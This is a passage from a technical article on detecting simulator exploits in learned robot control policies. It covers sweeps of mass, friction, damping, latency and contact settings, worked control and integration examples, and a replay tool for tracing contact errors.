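where F is the thrust turned into world coordinates, g the downward pull of gravity, T the torque from the rotors and J the rotational inertia. Doubling m alone halves the acceleration that a given thrust produces and has no direct effect on turning, as if someone had attached a weight at the drone's exact centre. Doubling J as well describes a drone made of denser material, which also responds more slowly to a turning command.

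Scaling every mass and every inertia by the same factor k has a simple interpretation. Dividing the equation of motion by k gives

M·a + c = τ/k + f/k

where M and c are the original values. The contact forces grow with the robot's weight, and the friction limit grows with them. The heavier robot therefore moves just like the original would with motors, joint springs and dampers k times weaker, apart from any change in the solver's errors. Stanton and colleagues compare their change in mass to a change in gravity, such as on another planet, but that is a different test. In doubled gravity, a robot that leaves the ground at a given speed rises only half as high. With doubled mass it rises just as high, although it has a harder time reaching that speed.

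Many sweeps change only the torso's mass. A heavier torso puts more load on the legs and moves the centre of mass, but the legs swing as freely as before. If performance falls, the robot may have lost its balance rather than run out of strength. Changing the torso's mass is the right test for a robot that will carry a backpack. If the concern is that the motors may be weaker than their data sheet states, the right test is to scale all masses and inertias. To find an exploit that involves the feet, an evaluator could change only the mass of the feet, which hardly affects the difficulty of the task.

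### Sweeps on simulated bodies

The published sweeps of these parameters measured robustness. They were not designed to find simulator exploits, and none described any behavior as an exploit. Their results can suggest where to look for exploits, but a drop in performance could equally reflect ordinary brittleness.

Varying torso mass and friction goes back to Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They trained each policy together with an adversary, a second policy that pushed on the robot to make it fail. They reasoned that extra forces can stand in for errors in the physics. High friction, for example, resembles a force at the feet that opposes the motion. For each task, they trained 50 policies from different random seeds at the default parameter values, then evaluated them at other masses and frictions. The default torso mass was 6.36 kilograms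 for HalfCheetah and 3.53 kilograms for both the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2D.

Policies trained without an adversary lost much of their reward when the friction differed from its training value, and policies trained with one lost less. This was hard to predict from the return at the default values, where the best Hopper policy trained without an adversary earned 3,614 and the best one trained with an adversary earned 3,590. When the researchers varied mass and friction together for Hopper and HalfCheetah, the policies trained with an adversary did better in most combinations.

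Pinto and colleagues left a swimming robot out of these tests because changes in mass and friction had little effect on it. The swimmer moves through a thick fluid and never touches the ground, so friction does not affect its task. Its flat friction profile is therefore not evidence of sound physics. Before drawing conclusions from a flat profile, an evaluator should confirm that the parameter affects the forces on the robot.

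Stanton and colleagues applied the same kind of test to soft actor-critic, a common training algorithm that rewards a policy for varying its actions as well as for doing the task. They trained ten policies for each of five bodies: Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant, and a humanoid. They then multiplied either all masses or all friction values by a constant. Their mass plots extend to about 16 times the default for Ant, 4 times for HalfCheetah, and around twice for the other three.

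Standard soft actor-critic policies lost a significant share of their return after slight changes. Hopper policies with a high return at the default friction did not always keep it on a more slippery floor. Training against an adversary that altered the robot's observations widened the range in which Hopper, Walker2D and Ant performed well, but helped much less with HalfCheetah and the humanoid.

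Stanton and colleagues compare methods by a single number, the area under the curve of return against the parameter. Unlike the worst case, this area changes little when someone extends the range into settings where every policy fails. But it doesn't capture the shape of the curve, which matters most in a search for exploits. A policy with a narrow peak, returning 4,000 over a width of 0.5, has the same area as a mediocre policy returning 1,000 over a width of 2.

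Averaging over seeds causes a similar problem. Suppose eight of ten trained policies earn 3,000 at every friction value, while the other two have learned an exploit and drop to zero as soon as friction changes. The average falls only to 2,400, which looks like mild brittleness. An evaluator looking for exploits should plot every policy's profile separately.

Joint damping has received less attention than mass and friction. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared standard soft actor-critic with a new version designed to handle unfavorable changes in the physics, training both on a fixed set of a million recorded steps per task. When the damping of HalfCheetah's back leg was varied by up to 50%, the new version kept an average return above 6,300 over 50 episodes per setting, while the standard version's return kept decreasing and fell below 5,950. With sound physics, return should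 decline gradually like this when a joint has to work against more resistance. The decline doesn't rule out an exploit, because an exploit might depend on ground contact and hardly respond to joint damping.

Cui and colleagues also tested Reacher, a two-jointed arm that moves its tip to a target. The default damping is 1.0, and the reported values run from 2.0 to 7.0. As damping increased from 2.0 to 6.0, the standard deviation of the standard policy's return rose from 1.45 to 1.84. This would make sense if slower joints delay the arm more when the target is far away than when it is close. All the reported values are above the default, so the test doesn't cover lower damping, where joints overshoot and a policy that relies on damping to stop the arm would perform poorly.

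In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) studied agents that learn a neural network model of the physics and use it to train their policy. They varied torso mass and friction for Hopper, and joint damping and gear ratio for Reacher, first one at a time and then in pairs. They took the Hopper parameters from the 2017 study, partly to avoid picking changes that would favor their own method. They used five training seeds and 20 episodes per policy. Performance declined as the parameters moved away from their default values, but it declined less when the agent planned each action with the learned model and assumed that outcomes would be somewhat worse than the model predicted.

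In one side experiment, Herremans and colleagues ran the planner without a safeguard against relying on the model in situations the model had learned poorly. The planner performed worse on Reacher than the original policy did without planning, which they attribute to exploitation of the model. The errors were in the learned network, however, so the result is not evidence about exploits of MuJoCo itself.

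Reusing the 2017 parameters makes studies comparable, but it also means researchers often vary torso mass and friction out of habit. Testing for a suspected exploit may require changing a parameter that none of these studies changed on its own, such as the mass of a foot.

The multirotor study tested robustness by giving the policy a wrong description of the drone. The success rate held up well under moderate errors in mass and motor response time, but was more sensitive to errors in the rotors' positions and angles. This is plausible because a policy that measures its height can correct for slightly too much or too little thrust, whereas a wrong rotor angle sends the force in the wrong direction. The policy had also trained on drones from 0.02 to 2 kilograms, so its tolerance for errors in mass is weak evidence of how a policy trained on a single drone would respond.

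### Benchmarks with adjustable physics

Some benchmarks include parameter changes, so evaluators don't have to write their own. RRLS, the robustness benchmark by Zouitine and colleagues, covers six MuJoCo robots and lets users vary one, two or three parameters at a time. The table gives some of its ranges, with masses in kilograms.

| Robot | Parameter | Range | Reference value | Range relative to reference |
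|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Friction | 0.1 to 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.25 to 10 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso mass | 0.1 to 7.0 | 6.36 | 0.02 to 1.1 |
| Hopper | Friction | 0.1 to 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.1 to 3 |
| Hopper | Torso mass | 0.1 to 3.0 | 3.53 | 0.03 to 0.85 |
| Walker | Friction | 0.1 to 4.0 | 0.7 | 0.14 to 5.7 |
| Walker | Torso mass | 0.1 to 5.0 | 3.53 | 0.03 to 1.4 |
| Ant | Torso mass | 0.1 to 3.0 | 0.33 | 0.3 to 9.1 |
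| Inverted pendulum | Pole mass | 1.0 to 31.0 | 4.90 | 0.2 to 6.3 |

These ranges let HalfCheetah's torso become far lighter but only 10% heavier, so they barely test how it handles extra load. Hopper's reference torso mass lies outside its range, so an evaluator who wants a profile centred on the nominal setting has to extend the range. RRLS also spaces its test values evenly. With ten friction values from 0.1 to 4.0, the first two are 0.1 and 0.53, so the grid would miss a narrow peak around HalfCheetah's reference friction of 0.4.

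In RRLS, results can differ greatly depending on whether performance is summarized by its worst case or its average. The benchmark's score is 0 for a policy trained only at the reference values and 1 for a policy trained against worst-case physics. On HalfCheetah, the method of Pinto and colleagues scored 0.13 for worst-case performance but −1.3 for average performance over the same parameter ranges, so it was slightly better than the reference-trained policy at the worst setting and considerably worse on average. A policy that performs poorly at every setting can still have a respectable worst case and vary little across settings, so neither result shows that its behavior is physically sound.

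Robust Gymnasium, a 2025 benchmark by Gu and colleagues, covers a broader collection of tasks. Users can disturb the policy's observations, its actions, the reward, and the environment (including its physics), either separately or together. A parameter sweep should change only the environment.

*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scheme for one to five simulated robot hands that play the piano. An evaluator can vary gravity, the friction between fingertips and keys, and the starting pose of the hands. Gravity and friction can change once per episode or at every step. Only a change that lasts the whole episode gives a clear point on a sensitivity profile, because if friction varies within an episode, the policy gets a single score for several friction values.

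For policies trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, disturbing the actions and starting poses reduced the reward most, and changing friction and gravity generally mattered less. This is plausible because a finger presses a key mainly by pushing straight down, so it needs friction only to keep from sliding sideways. The policy's actions are target joint positions, and the controllers that hold the joints there counteract part of any change in gravity. However, Xu and colleagues plot the reward at intervals during training, so their curves don't show how sensitive a single finished policy is to each change.

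### Manipulation policies driven by vision and language

Some policies control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the can in the basket". Camera images don't show how heavy an object is, and they usually don't show how slippery it is. So if the evaluator changes only the mass of an object at rest and reuses the same seeds, including those for the policy's own random choices, the arm should move in exactly the same way until it touches the object. If its path differs before then, something other than the mass probably changed, and the evaluator should check the test before interpreting the result.

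After contact, there is a limit like the one for walking robots. Two flat, vertical fingers that each squeeze with a force F can lift an object with an upward acceleration a only if

m·(g + a) ≤ 2·μ·F

The gripper in the earlier example, with 10 newtons per finger and a friction coefficient of 0.5, can hold at most about 1.02 kilograms still, or lift at most 0.85 kilograms with an acceleration of 2 m/s². A policy that lifts more than this is using faulty physics, unless a finger reaches under the object or something else supports it.

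When an object is moving, friction also affects the camera images before the gripper arrives. An object sliding across a table at speed v stops after a distance of v²/(2·μ·g). At half a metre per second, that is about 13 centimetres with a friction coefficient of 0.1 and 2.5 centimetres with a coefficient of 0.5. A policy that fails to catch the object may have misjudged where it would stop, even if its grasp is sound. This matters for DynamicVLA, a policy for handling moving objects, because its tests vary friction.

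Tests of robot policies rarely vary friction. LIBERO-Plus and Colosseum V2, two suites for testing the robustness of manipulation policies, mainly change the appearance, layout, size and pose of objects and the wording of the instruction. SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes from 2024 meant to predict how such policies perform on real robots, did include a test of physical properties. All three projects measured robustness and did not label exploits. A policy can succeed under every change of color, camera angle and wording while depending on the same contact error, because none of those changes affects the contact.

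Changing an object's size can unintentionally change its mass. If a simulator computes mass from a fixed density, an object that is 20% larger in every direction weighs 73% more. If the policy then drops it, the cause could be the wider grasp or the extra weight. An evaluator can separate the two by repeating the test with the larger object at its original mass, and then with the original-size object at the increased mass.

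## Changing latency

Latency affects when the policy's commands take effect, whereas mass, friction and damping affect the forces on the robot. Changing latency therefore matters most for fast movements.

### Observation delay, action delay, control period and jitter

Observation delay is the time a measurement takes to reach the policy. Action delay is the time between the policy's decision and the motors' response. An evaluator can add either delay with a buffer, a queue of recent values. For an observation delay of 20 milliseconds in a simulator with 5-millisecond steps, the buffer stores every new measurement and passes on the one from four steps earlier. For an action delay, the buffer holds back commands in the same way. When the buffer has too few entries at the start of an episode, Newton uses the oldest one.

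The delay doesn't have to be a whole number of steps. *QuadKAN* (2025), a training method for four-legged robots, blends the two nearest stored states. With 5-millisecond steps, a 13-millisecond delay means using 40% of the state from two steps ago plus 60% of the state from three steps ago.

For a frozen policy, observation and action delays of the same length usually have the same effect, because the effect depends on the total time from measurement to response. The effects differ if only some sensors are delayed. Sensors can refresh at different rates: *Observation History and Delay*, a page in the manual of mjlab, a robot-learning framework built on MuJoCo, gives example refresh rates of 30 times a second for a camera and 100 times a second for joint sensors. The effects also differ if the policy observes its own last action, because with an action delay, that action may not have reached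 the motors yet.

The control period is the time between two decisions. The motors usually hold the last command until the next one arrives, so a control period of 20 milliseconds acts roughly like 10 milliseconds of extra delay. To change the control period, the evaluator should change the number of physics steps per decision and keep the physics time step fixed, because a different time step would also change the contact errors. If the simulator gives one reward per decision, the return also needs a correction, because doubling the control period halves the number of rewards in an episode of the same duration.

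Jitter is variation in the delay from one step to the next. An example in mjlab's documentation allows actuator delays of 2 to 5 physics steps. If the delays are spread evenly, they average 3.5 steps, so the evaluator should compare the result with a fixed delay of 3.5 steps. Comparing it with zero delay would mix the effect of jitter with that of latency. Jitter gets less attention than fixed delay. For example, *RAPAC-DP* (2026), which trains policies to cope with late execution, tests only fixed delays and leaves jitter to future work.

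### Zero latency as the nominal setting

Many simulators have no delay unless an engineer adds one. The minimum and maximum observation delays in mjlab default to zero. The minimum command delay also defaults to zero in *Source code for isaaclab.actuators.actuator_pd_cfg*, the settings file for motor models in Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's robot-learning framework. Delay is optional in Newton. MuJoCo had no built-in delays for motors and sensors until version 3.5.0, released in February 2026.

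No real robot has zero latency. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a robot arm with three cameras takes about 30 milliseconds to get images to the computer, 5 to process them and 5 to run the policy. The plausible range for an arm like this might be 35 to 60 milliseconds, which doesn't include the simulator's nominal setting of zero.

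Because latency cannot be negative, a tolerance band around zero extends only upward, its asymmetry is always 1, and the local slope of the sensitivity profile at zero needs a one-sided formula. The lowest plausible latency is a more informative baseline for retention than zero latency, which the robot will never meet.

### How much delay sound control can tolerate

A policy that works at zero latency and fails at 10 milliseconds looks suspicious, but fast feedback control can behave this way without any help from false physics. Consider a mass of 1 kilogram that a controller holds at a target position. From the distance x to the target and the speed v, the controller computes the force

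F = −k_p·x − k_d·v

with gains k_p = 100 N/m and k_d = 14 N·s/m. Suppose the mass wobbles around the target as x = sin(ωt). The force is then

F = −A·sin(ωt + φ), where A = √(k_p² + k_d²·ω²) and φ = arctan(k_d·ω / k_p)

A 1-kilogram mass keeps up this wobble indefinitely if the force on it is −ω²·sin(ωt). The velocity term makes the controller's force lead this by the angle φ, which damps the wobble. A delay of T shifts the force back by the angle ω·T. The wobble therefore sustains itself when the force's amplitude A equals ω² and the delay cancels the lead, so that ω·T = φ.

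The frequency at which A = ω² is the crossover frequency, ω_c. The lead at that frequency is the phase margin. The longest delay the controller can tolerate, its delay margin, is the phase margin in radians divided by the crossover frequency:

T_max = φ / ω_c

For the gains above, A = ω² becomes ω⁴ = 196·ω² + 10,000, so the crossover is near 15.4 radians per second, or about 2.5 wobbles per second. The phase margin is about 65 degrees, or 1.14 radians, so the delay margin is 1.14 / 15.4 ≈ 0.074 seconds. If the delay exceeds about 74 milliseconds, the wobble grows and the controller loses control of the mass.

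Raising the gains to 10,000 and 140 makes the controller ten times as fast. The crossover rises to 154 radians per second, the phase margin stays at 65 degrees, and the delay margin shrinks to 7.4 milliseconds. In a sweep over 0, 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds, this controller would succeed only at zero. It would also fail with a control period of 20 milliseconds and no other delay. Yet its physics is sound, and a robot with fast enough sensors and electronics could use it unchanged, so a narrow latency band can come from fast but valid control.

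The formula is only a guide, because two gains can't fully describe a learned policy. For a policy that outputs torques, an evaluator can estimate the gains at a typical moment by slightly changing one observed joint angle or speed and recording how much the torque changes. If the delay margin calculated from these gains is close to the latency at which the policy fails, ordinary feedback instability is enough to explain the failure.

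### Agents trained under delay

Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) presented the real-world reinforcement learning suite and an early set of delay experiments on learned policies in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. The suite includes four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a moving cart, and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid body. They put a buffer between the agent and the simulator to delay either the actions or the observations by 0 to 20 steps. In separate runs, they delayed the reward by up to 100 steps.

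Returns fell as the delays grew, and action and observation delays did about equal damage. Reward delays mattered much less, and on most tasks the return dropped significantly only at around 100 steps. (A sweep of a frozen policy can leave reward delay out, because a policy that has stopped learning doesn't use the reward.)

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained new agents under each delay, for 30,000 episodes with each of five seeds, and averaged the return over the last 100 episodes. Their curves therefore show how much harder the task becomes for agents that had time to adapt to the delay, not how a frozen policy fails. In a latency sweep, such agents can serve as reference policies. If a frozen policy fails at a delay of three steps but an agent trained at that delay still does well, the task is still possible and the failure is due to the frozen policy.

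### Frozen policies with added delay

The same year, Yu, Liu and Turk added latency only at test time in *Protective Policy Transfer* (2020). They trained walking policies without latency in one physics engine, DART, and tested them in MuJoCo with latencies of 8 milliseconds for Hopper, 50 for Walker2D and 16 for HalfCheetah. The policies kept only 29%, 39% and 14% of their return, although they were trained with randomized masses, friction and other properties. Walker2D had the longest latency but lost the least. The test doesn't isolate latency, because the researchers also changed the engine and varied masses or the bounciness of the ground.

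Yu and colleagues also trained policies only to keep the robot from falling, and these kept 94% to 99% of their return in the same tests. These policies often brought the robot to a stable pose, such as standing upright. Holding a stable pose takes fewer fast corrections than running, which may explain why late commands affected them less.

Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *LoComposition*. They trained two policies for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, without any delay. The first policy bounds and spends 22% to 26% of the time in the air. The second, trained with a penalty on mechanical power, trots and always has at least one foot on the ground. They tested both policies on the same simulated terrain with and without an extra action delay of 20 milliseconds, or one control period. The delay increased the error in the robot's speed from 0.17 to 0.47 metres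 per second for the bounding policy, but only from 0.19 to 0.26 for the trotting one.

The ranking matched the results on the real robot. On a course with two platforms and a ramp down, the bounding policy failed all five runs and the trotting policy completed four. Both policies completed all five runs on flat ground, so bounding can't depend entirely on errors in the simulator's physics. Its sensitivity to delay looks like ordinary brittleness. The test used only two latencies, so it doesn't show the latency at which either gait starts to fail.

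A policy's output can also be insensitive to delay because the policy ignores its sensors. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) compares a policy with memory to one without, both trained with a latency of 76 milliseconds. With another 320 milliseconds of delay on the joint sensors, the policy with memory kept its stepping rhythm, and its thigh commands swung about three times as widely as those of the other policy. But the test was open-loop, meaning that both policies received observations from their training environment and their actions had no effect on what they observed next. A policy that ignored its sensors and repeated a fixed rhythm would do very well on such a test but might still make a robot fall over.

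The policy for the robot arm with 40 milliseconds of latency tolerated more delay than it had trained with. Its training included no randomized latency, yet it moved the real arm smoothly. When the researchers raised the time for running the policy to 60 milliseconds, the arm jittered strongly and performed much worse. The total latency was then about 95 milliseconds, if the cameras and processing took as long as before.

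### Large models with slow inference

Latency is a bigger problem for large models that turn camera images and written instructions into actions, because each run of the model takes longer. These models usually output a chunk of future actions at once, often 50. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) defines the inference delay as the time one run takes divided by the control period, rounded down. At 50 decisions per second, the control period is 20 milliseconds, so a run of 76 milliseconds is a delay of three steps.

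The plausible range of delays depends on where the model runs. In *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Agouzoul (2026) estimates that one such model, at the same control rate, has a delay of one step with a consumer graphics card next to the robot and 13 steps with a slow cloud server over a 4G connection. Agouzoul also tested delays from 0 to 20 steps on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, by feeding the policy old observations. With 400 episodes per setting, the success rate of a small model not trained for delay fell from about 61% to between 10% and 12%. With an added small network that corrected the actions at every step, the success rate was about 70% without delay and 58% at 20 steps, even though the original policy was still frozen.

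What the robot does while it waits for the next chunk also matters. Chen (2026), in *Same Path, Less Time*, ran a frozen model, π0.5, on one group of LIBERO tasks, with the arm either stopping during each inference or continuing with the old chunk. The table gives successes per 1,000 control steps, including the steps spent waiting, from 50 episodes per setting.

| Latency | Stop and wait | Keep moving |
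|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 9.27 | 9.27 |
| 150 ms | 6.12 | 7.99 |
| 400 ms | 4.48 | 7.36 |

Stopping mainly makes the task take longer. In a larger test with 400 episodes, Chen found that stopping had a success rate of 95.8% with 150 milliseconds of latency and 96.3% with none. In these tasks the objects stay where they are while the arm waits, so the success rate alone would make the policy look almost unaffected by latency. An evaluator therefore has to choose one way of executing chunks before the sweep and report it with the results.

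Black and colleagues ran a similar test on real robots, adding 100 and 200 milliseconds to the latency of π0.5 in six two-armed tasks, such as folding shirts and lighting a candle. With the stopping method, the rate of progress fell in proportion to the delay. With their own method, which makes each new chunk continue the motion already under way, the rate didn't fall. A third method averaged overlapping chunks, and at both added delays the arms oscillated so much that they triggered the robot's protective stop. Since this happened on real robots, a sudden failure under added latency is not by itself a sign of false physics.

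### What an exploit of zero latency would look like

These tests measured robustness or compared ways of coping with delay, and none was a search for exploits. Kordos and colleagues came close to one when they trained a third policy without limits on joint torque, speed and similar quantities. They report that it made progress by exploiting simulator inaccuracies. It broke one of the limits in about 53% of control steps, more often than any other. However, their delay test covered only the bounding and trotting policies, so it doesn't show how the third policy would have responded.

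Suppose a walking policy makes a decision at every 2-millisecond physics step. When a foot sinks slightly into the floor, the physics engine pushes it out over the next few steps. The policy detects the contact and reverses the knee torque from +20 to −20 newton-metres within one step, while the engine is still pushing. The two pushes combine, and the robot gains a little energy from every stride. On a real robot, the reversal would come many milliseconds later, and there would be no artificial push to combine it with.

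A delay of half a step would expose this. During the step when the torque reverses, the motor would apply +20 newton-metres for 1 millisecond and −20 for the next, which averages to zero. Evaluators can simulate this without changing the time step by applying the average of the old and new torques. If the robot relies on the exact timing of the reversal, its performance should collapse. The fast controller from the earlier example would barely be affected, because 1 millisecond is only about a seventh of its delay margin. With the same phase margin, a controller that failed at a 1-millisecond delay would need a k_p of about 540,000 N/m, or 540 newtons of force for every millimetre of error on a 1-kilogram mass. A collapse at such a short delay is therefore unlikely to come from ordinary feedback, although ruling out brittleness takes further tests.

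Many policies output target joint angles, and a simple controller inside the simulator turns these into torques. Newton's delay applies only to the targets, so the controller still reacts immediately to the current joint angles. If the controller produces the suspicious reversal, this delay could leave the exploit intact. In that case, the evaluator should delay the joint measurements that the controller uses or the torques it sends to the motors.

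A fast reversal can also occur without an exploit, because a policy may predict from the rhythm of its gait when the foot will land. Raising the floor by a few millimetres makes the foot land slightly earlier than predicted. If the torque still reverses within one timestep of contact, the policy is reacting to the contact itself, faster than any real robot could.

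## Changing contact stiffness, contact damping and solver settings

The torque-reversing walker gains energy only because the engine is still pushing its foot out of the floor when the knee reverses. How hard and how long the engine pushes depends on its contact model and solver settings. Sweeps of these values are hard to interpret because "stiffness" means different things in different engines.

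### How engines push bodies apart

The simplest contact model is a spring and damper. When two bodies overlap by a depth x, the engine pushes them apart with the force

f = k·x + c·dx/dt

where k is the contact stiffness and c the contact damping. MuJoCo's developers avoid this model because the force depends only on the overlap and how fast it changes. If a motor suddenly presses a foot harder into the floor, the spring pushes back harder only after the foot has sunk further. The simulator therefore makes an error at every step and keeps correcting it, which causes instability.

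MuJoCo starts from a target acceleration instead. For an overlap of depth x, the target for pushing the bodies apart is

a_ref = K·x + b·dx/dt

and the solver looks for forces that bring the bodies close to it. How close depends on a setting called the impedance, which lies between 0 and 1. At an impedance of 0.9, the resulting acceleration is roughly 90% of the target plus 10% of what would have happened without contact. Users normally choose K and b indirectly, through a time constant T and a damping ratio ζ. The time constant is roughly how long the overlap takes to disappear, and a damping ratio of 1 makes it disappear without a bounce. Apart from a correction for the impedance, K = 1/(T·ζ)².

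K is an acceleration per metre, so the contact force it produces grows with the mass of the body. With T = 20 milliseconds and ζ = 1, K is 2,500 per second squared. The contact then acts like a spring of about 2,500 N/m under a 1-kilogram body but only 25 N/m under a 10-gram can, so both objects sink in equally far under their own weight. Genesis' *Rigid constraint model* describes the same approach. Rapier's *integration parameters* explains that in Rapier, an open-source engine, users set a natural frequency and a damping ratio, which also makes contact softness independent of mass.

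PhysX tries to remove a whole overlap within one step, so with a step of 4 milliseconds, it must separate bodies that overlap by 20 millimetres at 5 metres per second. According to NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide*, this is why bodies that start out overlapping may explode, and the same can happen if someone drastically shortens the time step of a running simulation. The guide recommends limiting the speed at which the engine separates bodies. With a limit of 1 metre per second, removing the same overlap takes 20 milliseconds, or five steps.

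To make contacts softer, an evaluator lowers the stiffness k in a spring model, lengthens the time constant in MuJoCo, or lowers the speed limit in PhysX. Software that converts between these settings can distort a sweep. Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* explains that Newton converts stiffness and damping into MuJoCo's time constant and damping ratio, but uses MuJoCo's defaults of 20 milliseconds and 1.0 if either value is zero or negative. An evaluator who gradually lowers the damping would therefore get a well-damped contact at zero, and might think that the policy had recovered. At the stiff end, MuJoCo doesn't accept time constants shorter than two physics steps unless the user turns off a check. To catch such problems, an evaluator can drop an object at every setting, without the robot, and measure how far it sinks in and how high it bounces.

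### Stiffness values chosen for stability

Contact stiffness is partly a physical parameter. A pad 1 centimetre thick with an area of 10 square centimetres has a stiffness of about 500,000 N/m in a typical rubber and about 20 billion N/m in steel. A humanoid that has to walk on soft ground will meet different stiffnesses in the real world.

But the simulator also limits which values an engineer can use. A body of mass m on a spring of stiffness k oscillates at the natural frequency ω = √(k/m), in radians per second. MuJoCo gives the longest stable time step for ordinary integration methods as roughly

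Δt = 2/ω

For a 1-kilogram body and a 1-millisecond step, the stiffness can be at most 4 million N/m. The rubber pad is well below this limit, but the steel pad exceeds it by a factor of 5,000 and would need a step of about 14 microseconds. For a 10-gram can and a 4-millisecond step, the limit is 2,500 N/m.

Engineers therefore often choose a stiffness that keeps the simulation stable and fast, even if it is far below that of the real material. For a steel foot on concrete, 10,000 and 40,000 N/m are both much too soft, and the difference between them does not match any difference between real surfaces the foot would walk on. If a walking policy succeeds at one of these values and fails at the other, the policy is sensitive to a value that someone chose for convenience, but the failure is weak evidence about how it would do on real concrete.

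Contact damping is easier to check against reality because it determines how high objects bounce. With a damping ratio of 0.05, an object loses about 27% of its energy in each bounce, and measuring bounce heights with a ruler shows whether the real object does the same.

### A bounce that creates energy

A small example shows how a contact error can respond to a sweep. A 1-kilogram body falls onto a floor that acts as an undamped spring of 10,000 N/m. The simulator uses the explicit Euler method, which calculates the new position and the new velocity from the values at the start of the step:

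x(t + Δt) = x(t) + Δt·v(t)

v(t + Δt) = v(t) − Δt·ω²·x(t)

While the body touches the spring, and leaving out gravity, its energy is E = ½·m·(v² + ω²·x²). Inserting the two updates and multiplying out leaves

E(t + Δt) = E(t)·(1 + (ωΔt)²)

A real spring can only return the energy it has received, but here the energy grows at every step. With ω = 100 radians per second and a step of 1 millisecond, ωΔt is 0.1 and the energy grows by 1% per step. The contact lasts half an oscillation, π/ω, or about 31 steps, over which the growth compounds to 37%. A body dropped from 10 centimetres bounces back to almost 14, and after five bounces it reaches 48. A policy rewarded for height could learn to hold its legs stiff and gain height from the energy added during each contact.

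| Change | ωΔt | Energy gained per bounce | Height after five bounces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 37% | 48 cm |
| Time step halved | 0.05 | 17% | 22 cm |
| Mass quadrupled | 0.05 | 17% | 22 cm |
| Stiffness quadrupled | 0.2 | 85% | 2.2 m |
| Damping ratio of 0.05 | 0.1 | 0% | 10 cm |

Sweeping only the mass would be misleading, because the heavier body bounces less high, as an evaluator would also expect of a robot with limited motors that jumps without exploiting the simulator. Combining the mass, stiffness and time step sweeps reveals the exploit. Without damping, the gain depends only on Δt·√(k/m), so it stays at 37% when mass and stiffness are both quadrupled, or when stiffness is quadrupled and the time step is halved. If the evaluator plots height against Δt·√(k/m), the results of all three sweeps fall on one curve. A legitimate jump would not produce that curve, since the time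 step is a solver setting and not a physical property.

Damping changes the growth factor to 1 + (ωΔt)² − 2ζωΔt. The gain disappears at ζ = ωΔt/2, which is 0.05 here, or c = k·Δt = 10 newton-seconds per metre. The body then keeps returning to the height it fell from, as if the bounce were perfectly elastic. But it is still gaining false energy, because a real contact with this damping ratio would remove 27% of its energy at each bounce. More damping makes the bounces die out, and a policy that depends on them should fail.

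Mainstream engines use more stable methods. MuJoCo doesn't offer explicit Euler. Its developers describe semi-implicit Euler, which updates the velocity before the position, as strictly better and standard in physics simulation. With this method, the energy of an undamped spring fluctuates slightly but doesn't grow, as long as the time step is below the stability limit.

Other errors can still add or remove energy. According to MuJoCo's developers, a fast-spinning body with an uneven shape can gain energy if the engine integrates gyroscopic forces explicitly, and the recommended integrator corrects for this. In September 2026, they added an integrator that keeps contacts stable at any stiffness but also adds damping that grows with the time step. A policy could rely on false damping too, for example by landing a jump without the rebound that a real robot would have to absorb. A shorter time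 step would then bring the rebound back.

An evaluator can switch on some solver settings to remove a suspected error. At 5 metres per second and 4 milliseconds per step, an object moves 2 centimetres between collision checks, so it can pass through a thin wall without ever overlapping it. MuJoCo has an option that looks ahead for such collisions. If a policy gets an object through a wall, as the hide-and-seek agents did with their ramp, an evaluator could turn this option on and run the frozen policy again. MuJoCo can also check at every step whether its solver has converged. A policy whose successes cluster in steps with large solver errors is worth investigating.

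### An ant on softer and stiffer contacts

*Improving generalization of robot locomotion policies via Sharpness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* includes two maps of reward over contact stiffness and damping, both for the four-legged Ant in dFlex, a differentiable simulator from NVIDIA. dFlex can calculate gradients, which describe how a small change in an action would change the outcome. The training method SHAC (Short Horizon Actor-Critic) uses these gradients to improve the policy directly. PPO has to estimate the direction of improvement from trial runs, which is noisier and requires more runs.

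SHAC's policy reached higher peak rewards than PPO's, but its reward fell faster away from the best combinations, while PPO's was more even across the map. The researchers think this is because exact gradients lead SHAC into sharp optima, where a small change in the policy or the physics greatly reduces the reward, and the noise in PPO's gradient estimates tends to keep it out of them.

Based on this explanation, they changed SHAC's training to search for network weights where nearby weights also perform well. They then tested the policies with random noise mixed into the actions. The original SHAC policies lost reward steeply once noise made up about 5% of each action, while the new ones outperformed PPO up to about 15%. The new policies were also more robust to changes in friction.

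These results fit the explanation, but they neither establish nor rule out a contact exploit, which might also need precisely timed actions and produce a sharp peak. The study doesn't report the gaits across the map, or any tests with a different time step or on a real robot. The bouncing body example suggests halving the time step to learn more. If SHAC's peak then moved to about four times the stiffness, the policy would probably be relying on an integration error. If the peak stayed at the same stiffness, ordinary brittleness would be more likely.

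### Replaying an episode exactly

In an ordinary sweep, the policy reacts to the changed physics, and after a few seconds the robot may be doing something quite different from before. This makes it hard to trace a failure to one contact. A controlled replay avoids the problem by repeating a recorded episode with the same actions and changing one simulator value. Zhou and colleagues built a tool for this, SimuGuard, and used it on five manipulation benchmarks. It works as follows:

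1. Record the motor commands, positions, speeds and contacts at every physics step.
2. Flag any object that suddenly moves off after a contact, faster than gravity or the robot's own motion can explain.
3. Rebuild the scene from its seed, apply the recorded commands from the first step, and check that every recorded number matches.
4. Replay the episode again, but change one value 0.1 seconds before the flagged event.
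5. Let the benchmark's own success check score the result.

PhysX can't restore a saved state exactly once bodies are touching, and episodes that continue from such a state drift apart by millimetres to centimetres, so SimuGuard always starts from the beginning. In LIBERO, which runs on MuJoCo, all 400 episodes replayed exactly, but none of 33 did when the researchers left out the stored starting values for the constraint solver.

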